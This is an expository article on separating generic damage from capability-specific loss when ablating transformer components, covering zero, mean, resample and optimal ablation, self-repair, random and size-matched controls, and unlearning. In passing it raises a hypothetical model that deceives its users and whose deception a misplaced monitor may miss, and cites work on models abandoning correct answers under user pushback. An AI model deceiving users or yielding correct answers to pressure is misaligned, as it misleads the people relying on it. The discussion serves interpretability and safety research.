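# Controlling for generic damage when attributing a capability to model components

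## What is generic damage, and why does it mislead?

Many results in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, are localisation claims. A localisation claim is that something a language model can do, such as arithmetic or recalling some fact, depends on a particular set of parts inside the network. The usual evidence is a removal experiment, in which a researcher disables those parts and finds that the model stops getting sums right, for example. But disabling parts of a network often makes it worse at everything, including arithmetic. This loss across tasks is called generic damage, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the loss of one capability using a removal experiment alone.

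### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are nearly all transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most later work follows the description of this process that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, so that after layer $L$ the stream is a plain sum:

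$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's two blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

The attention block moves information between positions. Its attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with roughly two to four billion parameters, which have between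 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Some studies work instead with directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers in the stream. "Component" here means anything that a researcher can remove or change separately, from a whole layer down to a single weight.

The shared stream also causes damage to spread. A block late in the network receives the sum of everything upstream of it, so removing one term changes the input to every later block, including blocks unrelated to the task under study.

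### Ablation, circuits and unlearning

Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the model runs, by putting a reference value such as zero or an average in its place. (The choice of value matters a good deal.) In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the effect of ablating a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is the difference between two scores:

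$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

$M$ is any measure of performance, $f$ is the model, and $\tilde h_S$ is the reference value. The intervention doesn't change the weights, so removing it restores the original model.

A network can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit. Given the text A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed B last time and copies it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested the general idea behind such findings, that models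 carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks. They use "knock out" a circuit to mean running the model without it. If the idea were strictly true, the rest of the model would be useless for the task.

Unlearning changes a model's weights through further training. It uses a forget set, the data whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, the data on which its behavior should stay the same. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable. This objective doesn't protect the rest of the model, so researchers commonly add ordinary training on the retain set. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) treats this combination as the classical one.

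Researchers disagree about what counts as successful unlearning. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for reserving the word "unlearning" for procedures that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. They say that WMDP, a widely used set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, instead measures whether a capability has been suppressed. They also observe that the most common sign of success in the literature is that the model now fails questions about the forgotten material. Like a drop in performance after ablation, this failure could be the result of generic damage.

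### The inference and a case where it fails

In general form the inference runs: remove $S$; capability $C$ fails; so $C$ depends on $S$. The set $S$ is the candidate set.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of neurons whose removal would wreck a model. They found that removing three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was enough. The model answered "What is 2 + 2?" with 4 before the ablation and printed a row of slashes afterwards.

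Removing three neurons cut the model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 14.2% to zero. But the model also scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues ran, including tests of graduate-level science and following simple instructions, and it answered a question about the capital of France with slashes. A researcher who had run only a mathematics test could have mistaken the three for mathematics neurons. Qin and colleagues found the same collapse in two other models of similar size.

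Anyone who reads the slashes can see that the model is damaged, but the scores alone don't show it. One of the seven benchmarks accepted answers only in a fixed wording, so a model that can no longer write a sentence scores zero regardless of what knowledge it retains. Milder damage is harder to spot because the text stays fluent. A model that has become slightly less accurate at every step may look normal in conversation and still fail long calculations, where one wrong digit makes the result wrong.

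The same thing happens in unlearning. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes how an optimiser that overshoots can erase neighbouring capabilities along with the target, often leaving a model that produces gibberish. Such a model fails every question about the forget set, which a careless reader could mistake for perfect unlearning.

### One measurement, two unknowns

Write $\Delta_C(S)$ for the drop in performance on $C$ when $S$ is gone. Then

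$$\Delta_C(S) = \text{specific loss} + \text{generic damage}$$

where generic damage is the part of the drop that comes from the model's having become worse in general, and specific loss is whatever remains. Take an invented case: a model solves 80% of a set of sums, and 30% after the ablation. If 45 of the 50 lost points are generic, $S$ has little to do with arithmetic in particular. If 5 are, the localisation claim looks rather good. The experiment returns 50 in both cases.

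Further measurements on the ablated model will not split the figure into its generic and specific terms. The models that would isolate each term do not exist. A model with exactly the general harm that the ablation caused, but with its machinery for arithmetic intact, would show the generic term alone. A model that had lost only that machinery would show the specific term.

What researchers can measure is a stand-in. They can look at how far other tasks fell, which tells them about arithmetic only if those tasks are about as fragile as arithmetic is. Or they can remove some other set $R$ and subtract:

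$$\text{estimated specific loss} = \Delta_C(S) - \Delta_C(R)$$

This comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that removing $R$ does as much general harm as removing $S$. Most disagreement over controls is about how to choose $R$ to make that assumption believable.

Adding the two kinds of harm together is also just a bookkeeping convention, because general harm may make the loss of a specialised head worse than it would otherwise have been, and then the two can't be cleanly separated. A score also can't show further harm once it reaches its minimum. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small, an early 124-million-parameter model, an arithmetic test on which it scored 0.0% before any ablation, so accuracy would have shown no harm from any intervention. Huang instead measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer,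 which could still change.

### Three claims that get run together

"These components matter for arithmetic" can mean at least three things.

Attributing a capability $C$ to a set of components $S$ can mean only that removing $S$ lowers performance on $C$, a weak claim that nearly any large enough set will satisfy. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that mixes two kinds of attention layer. Removing 18 layers of one kind raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 268,337. An intact model of ordinary quality scores in the tens or below, so those layers plainly matter. But removing 18 layers at random raised perplexity to 1,748,920 on average, about six and a half times as high, so the chosen layers were, if anything, less important than a random set of the same size.

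A stronger claim is that $S$ matters more for $C$ than comparable parts do. Definitions of "necessary" differ on whether they include this comparison. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and compare it with random components only when they describe how to run the test. Li and Subramani include the comparison in the definition because, they argue, removing any components reduces the network's capacity somewhat. Their definition is more useful, since the one without the comparison is so easy to satisfy.

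Showing that $S$ is necessary for $C$ does not establish that it is specific to $C$, meaning that it matters more for $C$ than for other tasks. The neurons that Qin and colleagues found illustrate the difference. In the 70-billion-parameter models, masking up to a thousand random neurons raised perplexity only gradually, whereas masking a handful of the neurons they identified destroyed the model. These neurons matter far more than comparable parts, but they have no particular connection with arithmetic.

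Huang's main experiment is a less extreme and probably more typical case. In the copying task, the model is given four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads whose individual removal hurt most on half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five. Removing the chosen heads also hurt copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139 nats, but random sets showed at least as large a difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. Some of the effect may therefore be generic disruption. Four of the five heads are in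 the first two layers, which might do processing that everything later relies on. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the chosen heads did pass this test of specificity, so the result can differ between models.

Some losses are largely specific to one capability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the five heads most important for a set of school word problems in Llama-3.1-8B were zeroed, arithmetic performance dropped 60.2% and a general score dropped 1.0%. Zeroing five random heads did not change arithmetic performance beyond the noise. Without the general score and the random-head comparison, the 60.2% drop would be much weaker evidence that the five heads matter specifically for arithmetic.

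### Four families of control

Each family of control takes away one rival explanation of the drop.

- A random control removes components picked by chance, or a random direction, and so tests whether any intervention of that kind would have had the same effect.
- A size-matched control makes the random set as large as the candidate set, often with the same types of component from the same layers, and so deals with the possibility that the drop reflects only how much of the network is gone.
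- A loss-matched control is an intervention elsewhere, adjusted until it raises the model's general loss equally, which answers the objection that the candidate removal simply did more overall harm.
- A cross-task control compares the harm to the target task with the harm to other tasks, or with the harm from removing other tasks' components, and so tests whether $S$ is machinery that every task needs.

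*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026), which studies directions linked to a model giving up an answer, tests for generic damage by also ablating a direction that had failed the study's validation checks. If ablating that direction had also changed behaviour, the method would have been disturbing models in some generic way.

A study that passes one control still needs the others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tested whether models with certain parameters removed could still predict recordings of brain activity. It included a random control, but removing the parameters also raised perplexity enormously. According to the paper's discussion, general corruption could explain part of the result, and a loss-matched comparison is one of the missing tests.

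### Why it counts in practice

Model editing is the most direct application of localisation. A method such as ROME finds the MLP block that appears to hold a fact and changes a weight matrix there. If the block instead does work that many tasks share, the edit will affect all of them. Barez and colleagues note that ROME and its successor MEMIT had substantial side effects on general ability, though they say more recent methods have largely reduced them.

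Generic damage is a more serious problem when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants a model to forget how to write malware, for example, will look for a lower score on malware questions, but weakening the whole model also lowers that score. Users then get a worse product, and the knowledge may still be in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to do excessive damage. Targeting parameters more precisely may not solve this. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), even methods that select parameters carefully cannot fully isolate what the model should forget, because it shares regions of the network with what the model should keep.

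Generic damage can also undermine safety claims that rest on a model's internals. Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability work. Suppose a team ablates some heads, finds that the model stops deceiving its users, and reports that deception is located in those heads. If the ablation only made the model too incoherent to sustain a deception, the result doesn't show where deception is located, and a monitor that tracks those heads in the intact model may be tracking the wrong components.

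## How much of the damage comes from the way a component is removed?

The residual stream is a sum, so ablating a component means replacing its term with some other value, even if that value is zero. Part of the measured drop can come from this replacement value.

Suppose an attention head adds the vector $a(x)$ to the residual stream on input $x$, and everything else adds up to $r(x)$. Later layers normally receive $r(x) + a(x)$. Ablation replaces $a(x)$ with $\tilde a$, so they receive $r(x) + \tilde a$ instead. The common methods differ only in their choice of $\tilde a$.

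- Zero ablation sets $\tilde a = 0$, so later layers receive $r(x)$ alone. If the head's output is usually far from zero, that sum may never have occurred in training.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of inputs. Later layers receive the same contribution every time, with nothing in it about the current text. The average can still be a value that the component never produces: a neuron that is always near −2 or +2 may average zero.
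- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, drawn at random. The value is a natural one, but it belongs to a different text, so the stream now carries information about two texts at once.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least harm, which researchers have to search for.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divided the harm from any ablation into two effects, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information that the replacement carries instead. The replacement can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training, making later activations incoherent. Only the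 deletion effect reflects what the component contributed. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, made much the same distinction between removing information and adding noise.

Zero looks like the absence of a signal, but it often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. For a neuron with activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they place any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

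$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

The scale $\lambda$ puts a neuron's normal value at 1, its value on the opposite statement at $-1$, and the midpoint, which favours neither statement, at 0. For example, suppose a hypothetical neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = -2$, so it signals "false" twice as strongly as it would on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives $\lambda = +2$, which strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation sets the neuron near the midpoint on average, but not for each pair. With both methods, $\lambda$ depends on the data, so the strength of the intervention varies from prompt to prompt.

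*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures from normal activations across a wide range of intervention methods. Some were harmless, but others could activate circuits that play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour and so give misleading support to a hypothesis.

### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation is an attempt to keep deletion and get rid of as much spoofing as possible. Li and Janson write $g(a)$ for the average loss on a task when the component's output is fixed at $a$, measured against the intact model's own predictions:

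$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X),\, M(X))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a g(a)$$

$M$ is the intact model, $M_a$ is the model with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The optimal gap is $g(a^*)$.

This gap is the minimum of $g$, so it is a lower bound on the gaps from zero, mean and resample ablation. Zero ablation has the gap $g(0)$, and mean ablation has $g(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the mean. Resample ablation draws a random value $A$, so its gap is the average of $g(A)$ over the draws, which can't be below the minimum either. The argument requires the replacement to be independent of the current input. It doesn't cover methods that take the replacement from a closely related prompt, such as one with only the names changed, because that value still carries information about the original.

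The constant $a^*$ carries no more information about the input than zero or the mean does. If the model performs better with $a^*$, the difference can't be due to lost information, so Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing.

One comparison of ablation methods used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For the median head or MLP block, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap and 17.7% of the resample gap. By this measure, spoofing accounted for roughly 89%, 67% and 82% of the gaps from the three standard methods. These shares are large, but they come from one narrow task in a small, old model.

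If anything, the shares are too low, because Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, which may stop short of the true minimum. They also point out that some spoofing remains even at the minimum, since every possible value may convey some information. The best constant for IOI need not be the best for arithmetic, which complicates comparisons between tasks, because a researcher who optimises separately for each task is not applying the same intervention to both.

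### When the drop is too small

An ablation can also understate a component's role in the intact model, because later components may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises that logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when resample ablation replaces the layer's output and everything downstream runs on the altered stream.

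For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn such backups.

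In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

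Some of it requires no backup component at all. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length (the step is called LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in a simpler form). Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with nothing downstream but this step,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

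where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Say the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation removes that contribution. With $S/S' = 1.02$ the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. With $S/S' = 1.05$ it *rises* by about 0.23, and a useful head looks harmful. Rushing and Nanda did find such rises under zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. The replacement value matters here too: for one head, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the factor shrank on 90.66% of tokens under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

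Backup heads can almost completely hide the effect of removing a component. GPT-2 small has three "name-mover" heads that help write the correct name in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the model's margin between the right and wrong names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. This understates the heads' importance, because eight other heads, which earlier work had identified as backups, were compensating. Removing the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

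Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any test of single heads on the intact model. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect with and without the name-movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name-movers are removed. On a scale where 1 means that every known backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance, the method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method using only the intact model. To check whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name-movers in task damage, change in output and depth. When they removed those sets instead of the name-movers, the score fell to 0.40.

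Redundancy makes the problem general. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which several components carry the same signal, so removing any one of them does not stop the behaviour, even though restoring any one is enough to produce it.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair is a counterweight that was already active: a later neuron opposes an earlier one in proportion to the earlier one's signal, so weakening the signal weakens the opposition. They fitted the later neuron's contribution to the model's verdict as a straight line,

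$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$ marking a counterweight. Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited. That is good evidence for counterweights in true-or-false judgements, but they chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, and it's unclear how far the account extends to the noisy behaviour on ordinary text.

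### Do findings survive another replacement value?

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often don't state which replacement value, metric, or reference data they chose. Where researchers have varied the replacement value, the results are mixed.

Removing the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B hurts arithmetic nearly as much under mean ablation as under zeroing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports drops in arithmetic of 55.4 points under mean ablation and 60.2 under zeroing. On the school word problems used to find the heads, the drops were 36.3 and 40.6 points, and the general score fell by 1.0 with either method. Spoofing specific to zeroing is therefore not the main cause of the loss. However, the paper has no mean-ablation figures for random heads, so under that method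 the general score is the only evidence that the loss is specific to arithmetic.

The method mattered far more when Pochinkov and colleagues removed large random sets of attention neurons, the numbers inside a head just before its output matrix. In Mistral 7B, they ablated the same half of these neurons in several ways and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% when they replaced the neurons' activations with their means, to 48.0% with zeros, and to 26.1% with activations taken from random tokens. Resampling from ordinary text would presumably do less damage. The ranking of methods also differed between models. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, random-token resampling gave the lowest loss of all the methods once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

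In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights, rather than activations, to zero and compared the language errors that followed damage to attention and to MLP blocks. To test whether the choice of zero mattered, they repeated part of the experiment on one model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, replacing the removed weights with the mean of the whole matrix, of each row or of each column. For this check, they compared simple features of the generated text instead of scoring symptoms as in the main study.

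With the whole-matrix mean, the difference between attention and MLP damage pointed in much the same direction as with zeros, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would be identical). But this is a weak test, because the mean was almost zero, with replacement values that had 0.002 times the norm of the weights they replaced. Row and column means were somewhat larger, at 0.025 and 0.049 times, and the similarity fell to 0.38 and 0.40. The overall size of the disturbance changed less than the pattern of errors did. Roll and colleagues call the conclusion narrow, which seems right, because the check shows that exact zeros aren't essential but doesn't show whether the pattern would survive a substantially different replacement.

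### Matching the method, and what matching leaves

The Mistral result shows why a candidate set and its control need the same treatment. If a researcher replaced the same neurons with means in one run and random-token activations in another, the results would differ by 24 points. The candidate and control have to match in the replacement value, the data behind any mean or resampled value, and where in the network the replacement happens. With resampling, both sets also need enough draws to average out the noise. For optimal ablation, the researcher has to fit constants for the control as carefully as for the candidate.

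Even then, subtracting the control's drop removes spoofing only if both sets spoof equally, and there is reason to doubt this. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons have activations centred on zero but a minority don't, so setting a neuron to zero is a mild change for some and a severe one for others. Selection can make this worse, because a search that ranks components by how much ablating them hurts performance will tend to pick those with especially disruptive replacement values. A random control contains only its ordinary share of such components, so the candidate set looks more special than it is.

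Self-repair can bias the comparison the other way. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If the candidate heads have backups and the random heads don't, subtracting the damage from removing the random heads understates the candidate heads' role. The two biases may not cancel. Repeating both removals with a clearly different replacement value can expose the first bias. Removing suspected backups along with the candidate heads, and enlarging the random set to match, can expose the second.

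## What does a random control of the same size rule out?

Even when the candidate set and its control get the same replacement value, the experimenter must choose which components go into the control. The simplest choice is a random set of the same size, which tests whether the harm comes merely from how much of the network is missing.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Split the data in half, and use one half to choose the candidate set $S$.
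2. Draw $B$ random sets of the same size as $S$.
3. Ablate $S$ and each random set in the same way, and measure the drop on the target task using the other half of the data.
4. Count the random sets that do at least as much harm as $S$. If there are $k$ of them, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If $S$ were no different from a random set, it would be one of $B+1$ interchangeable sets, and its chance of ranking among the top $k+1$ would be $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The added 1 counts $S$ itself, so $p$ is never zero.

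With $B$ random draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. Qin and colleagues compared their critical neurons with the average of ten random trials. Ten trials can't give a p-value below 0.09, though the effects were large enough that a p-value wasn't needed.

Running several tests at once requires more random sets. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested 16 sets of neurons against 320 random sets each. Under the Holm correction, which guards against chance results across many tests, the smallest of 16 p-values has to be at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. With 320 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/321, or about 0.003115, just under that limit. With 200, no set of neurons could have passed, however much harm it did.

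The data split matters because when a researcher measures 144 heads and keeps the five with the largest effects, noise has probably helped some of them into the top five. Even if no head were special, those five would tend to beat random sets on the same data, but they would have no such advantage on fresh data.

Using the same data to select components and test them can inflate the measured effect. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied an image-denoising model and selected 140 channels, roughly its equivalent of neurons, that respond to optical illusions. Zeroing these channels cut the illusion signal at a later layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for 500 random sets of 140 channels (p = 0.008). But they had used the same 35 images for selection and testing. When they held out one image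 at a time, the median reduction was 21.8%. This would not stand out from the random sets, whose 95% range was −21.4% to 28.2%, although a median over single images isn't strictly comparable with that range. Near-copies in the data can also inflate an effect. The image collection came with mirrored versions, and including them had raised the measured reduction by 89%.

A researcher who can't spare the data can run the same search on the control. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for attention heads whose outputs predict whether a model will give up a correct answer when the user objects. They scanned up to 1,920 heads per model, and the best of that many will look good even by chance. To account for this, they shuffled the outcome labels 200 times, recorded the best score of any head each time, and required the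 best score with the real labels to beat 95% of those recorded scores.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang ran the four-step test on the word-copying task, with 100 examples in each half and 1,000 draws, but first had to correct an error in the ablation. An attention block multiplies each head's output $z_h$ by that head's part of an output matrix and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{Attn} = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

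Removing head $h$ means setting $z_h$ to zero. The code Huang was auditing instead zeroed a slice of the block's output. This deleted part of every head's contribution, because the matrix had already mixed all the heads together. In GPT-2 small, zeroing the first 64 numbers of the output can be mistaken for removing the first head, because the stream has 768 numbers and each of the 12 heads in a layer has 64.

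Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A random control might not expose such a mistake, because the random sets go through the same faulty code, and some slices of the stream presumably matter more than others. Huang guarded against it by testing the code directly. The corrected version must change only the chosen head's numbers, and switching it off must restore the original output exactly.

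With the corrected method, Huang got these results, in nats. The brackets give the 5th to 95th percentile of the 1,000 draws.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to copying: chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Harm to copying: random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Harm to copying: random heads from the same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
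| Copying minus arithmetic: chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic: random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

Huang removed the heads one at a time, so 0.412 is the average of five separate effects, not the effect of removing all five together. Each control is also the average of five numbers from the same list of 144, so 1,000 draws required no extra computation. But this design can't detect heads that compensate for each other when one is removed.

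No random set reached 0.412, so $p$ is 1/1,001. The unrestricted draws could include the chosen heads, and about one in six would have included at least one, which made this control slightly stricter than necessary. The layer-matched control excludes the chosen heads and replaces each with another from its layer. Compared with unrestricted draws, this raised the average harm in GPT-2 small, where four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, and lowered it in DistilGPT2. Layer matching also leaves fewer sets to draw from. GPT-2 small has 481 million possible sets of five heads, but only about 10,000 match the chosen heads' layers, which is still plenty here.

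The same heads did not stand out from the random sets in how much more ablating them hurt copying than arithmetic. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078), and about 270 did in the larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that the heads have an effect beyond matched controls in GPT-2 small, but does not claim that they have a specific role in copying.

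### Other ways to match size

The number of components is a good measure of size only when they are all the same type. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has as many weights as 24 attention heads, so a set of five components that includes an MLP block is much larger than a set of five heads. A researcher with a mixed candidate set can choose a random control with the same number of each type, or with the same total number of parameters.

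A random set matched on number, type and layer may still differ in how active its components are. Zeroing a nearly inactive neuron changes almost nothing, so zeroing a set of very active neurons can do more damage than zeroing a random set, whatever the neurons do. Several recent studies match on activity for this reason. Most of them use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, ideally with one meaning each.

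*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature that responds to a single token with five random controls of similar activation strength, measured at the same positions in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the single-token features did more damage than ablating their controls, even in the least active quarter. On a scale from 0 (no tendency to do more damage) to 1 (always more damage), they scored 0.27 to 0.43 in that quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the most active one. Activity therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, but the difference grows with activity.

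How often a feature is active can matter too. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) concerns 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B that seem to help the model correct itself while researchers are steering it. The controls were three random sets of 26 features with similar activation frequency and strength. Ablating the original features reduced self-correction, but ablating the random ones didn't. Both ablations affected the quality of the model's first attempt similarly, which is some evidence that they did similar general harm. Three sets are too few to show how much the effects vary between random sets.

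*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measures the strength of an intervention in standard deviations instead. It shifts the activations of neurons linked to one language and, as a control, shifts random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons had about 1% of the effect of shifting the language neurons. It caused the same damage to the target language as to the others (0.013 on the paper's scale), whereas shifting the language neurons caused only 0.006 to the others. So moving neurons that far from their usual values isn't enough by itself to cause the larger effect. But a random neuron may have little influence on anything, so the result doesn't show whether the language neurons are special among *influential* neurons.

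Features can look important when compared with a random control but less so when compared with a stricter one. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active both when a model answers a question directly and when it reasons first. Ablating these shared features lowered the probability of the model's answer. Ablating an equal number of random active features barely changed it. A norm-matched control, which added random features until the removed vector was as long as the one removed with the shared features, also had little effect. But ablating an equal number of the most active features did slightly more damage than ablating the shared ones.

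Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of how important the shared features are, since nobody selected them for their activity. Alternatively, the shared features may largely be the most active ones. The norm-matched control is evidence against size alone as the explanation, but many weak features can add up to the same norm as a few strong ones without resembling them.

### A low average and a long tail

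Most components matter little for any one task, so the average random set is easy to beat. Huang's random mean of 0.029 nats is roughly the average effect over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so their separate effects add up to about 4.2 nats. The five chosen heads account for half of that, 2.1 nats, and the other 139 average about 0.015 nats each.

However, a few components are so important that the occasional random set does enormous damage. Wilam found this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for program code. For each element of the Python language, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that respond to it most (7,373 of 147,456). For 16 of these elements, the grammar fixes what comes next in certain places, and Wilam measured how much worse the model predicted those places after zeroing the neurons. At the end of pretraining, the median rise in loss was 0.40 nats more than for the average random set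 of 7,373. The largest difference was 5.95 nats, for `try`, where the starting loss was just 0.088.

Some of the random sets happened to contain neurons that much of the model depends on, and the spread kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. Wilam therefore couldn't follow the usual practice of measuring an effect in standard deviations above the control, and instead counted how many of the 16 elements exceeded the average random set. Fourteen did, which would happen about 0.2% of the time if each had an even chance. Only 8 exceeded all 320 random sets.

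The count of 14 is cautious in one way, because fewer than half of the sets exceed the mean when a distribution has a long upper tail. But the calculation treats the 16 elements as independent, even though their neurons overlap. Wilam found that the selected neurons were concentrated among those that respond to many elements at once. A random set contains these neurons only at their ordinary rate, so part of the difference may come from neurons that process code in general.

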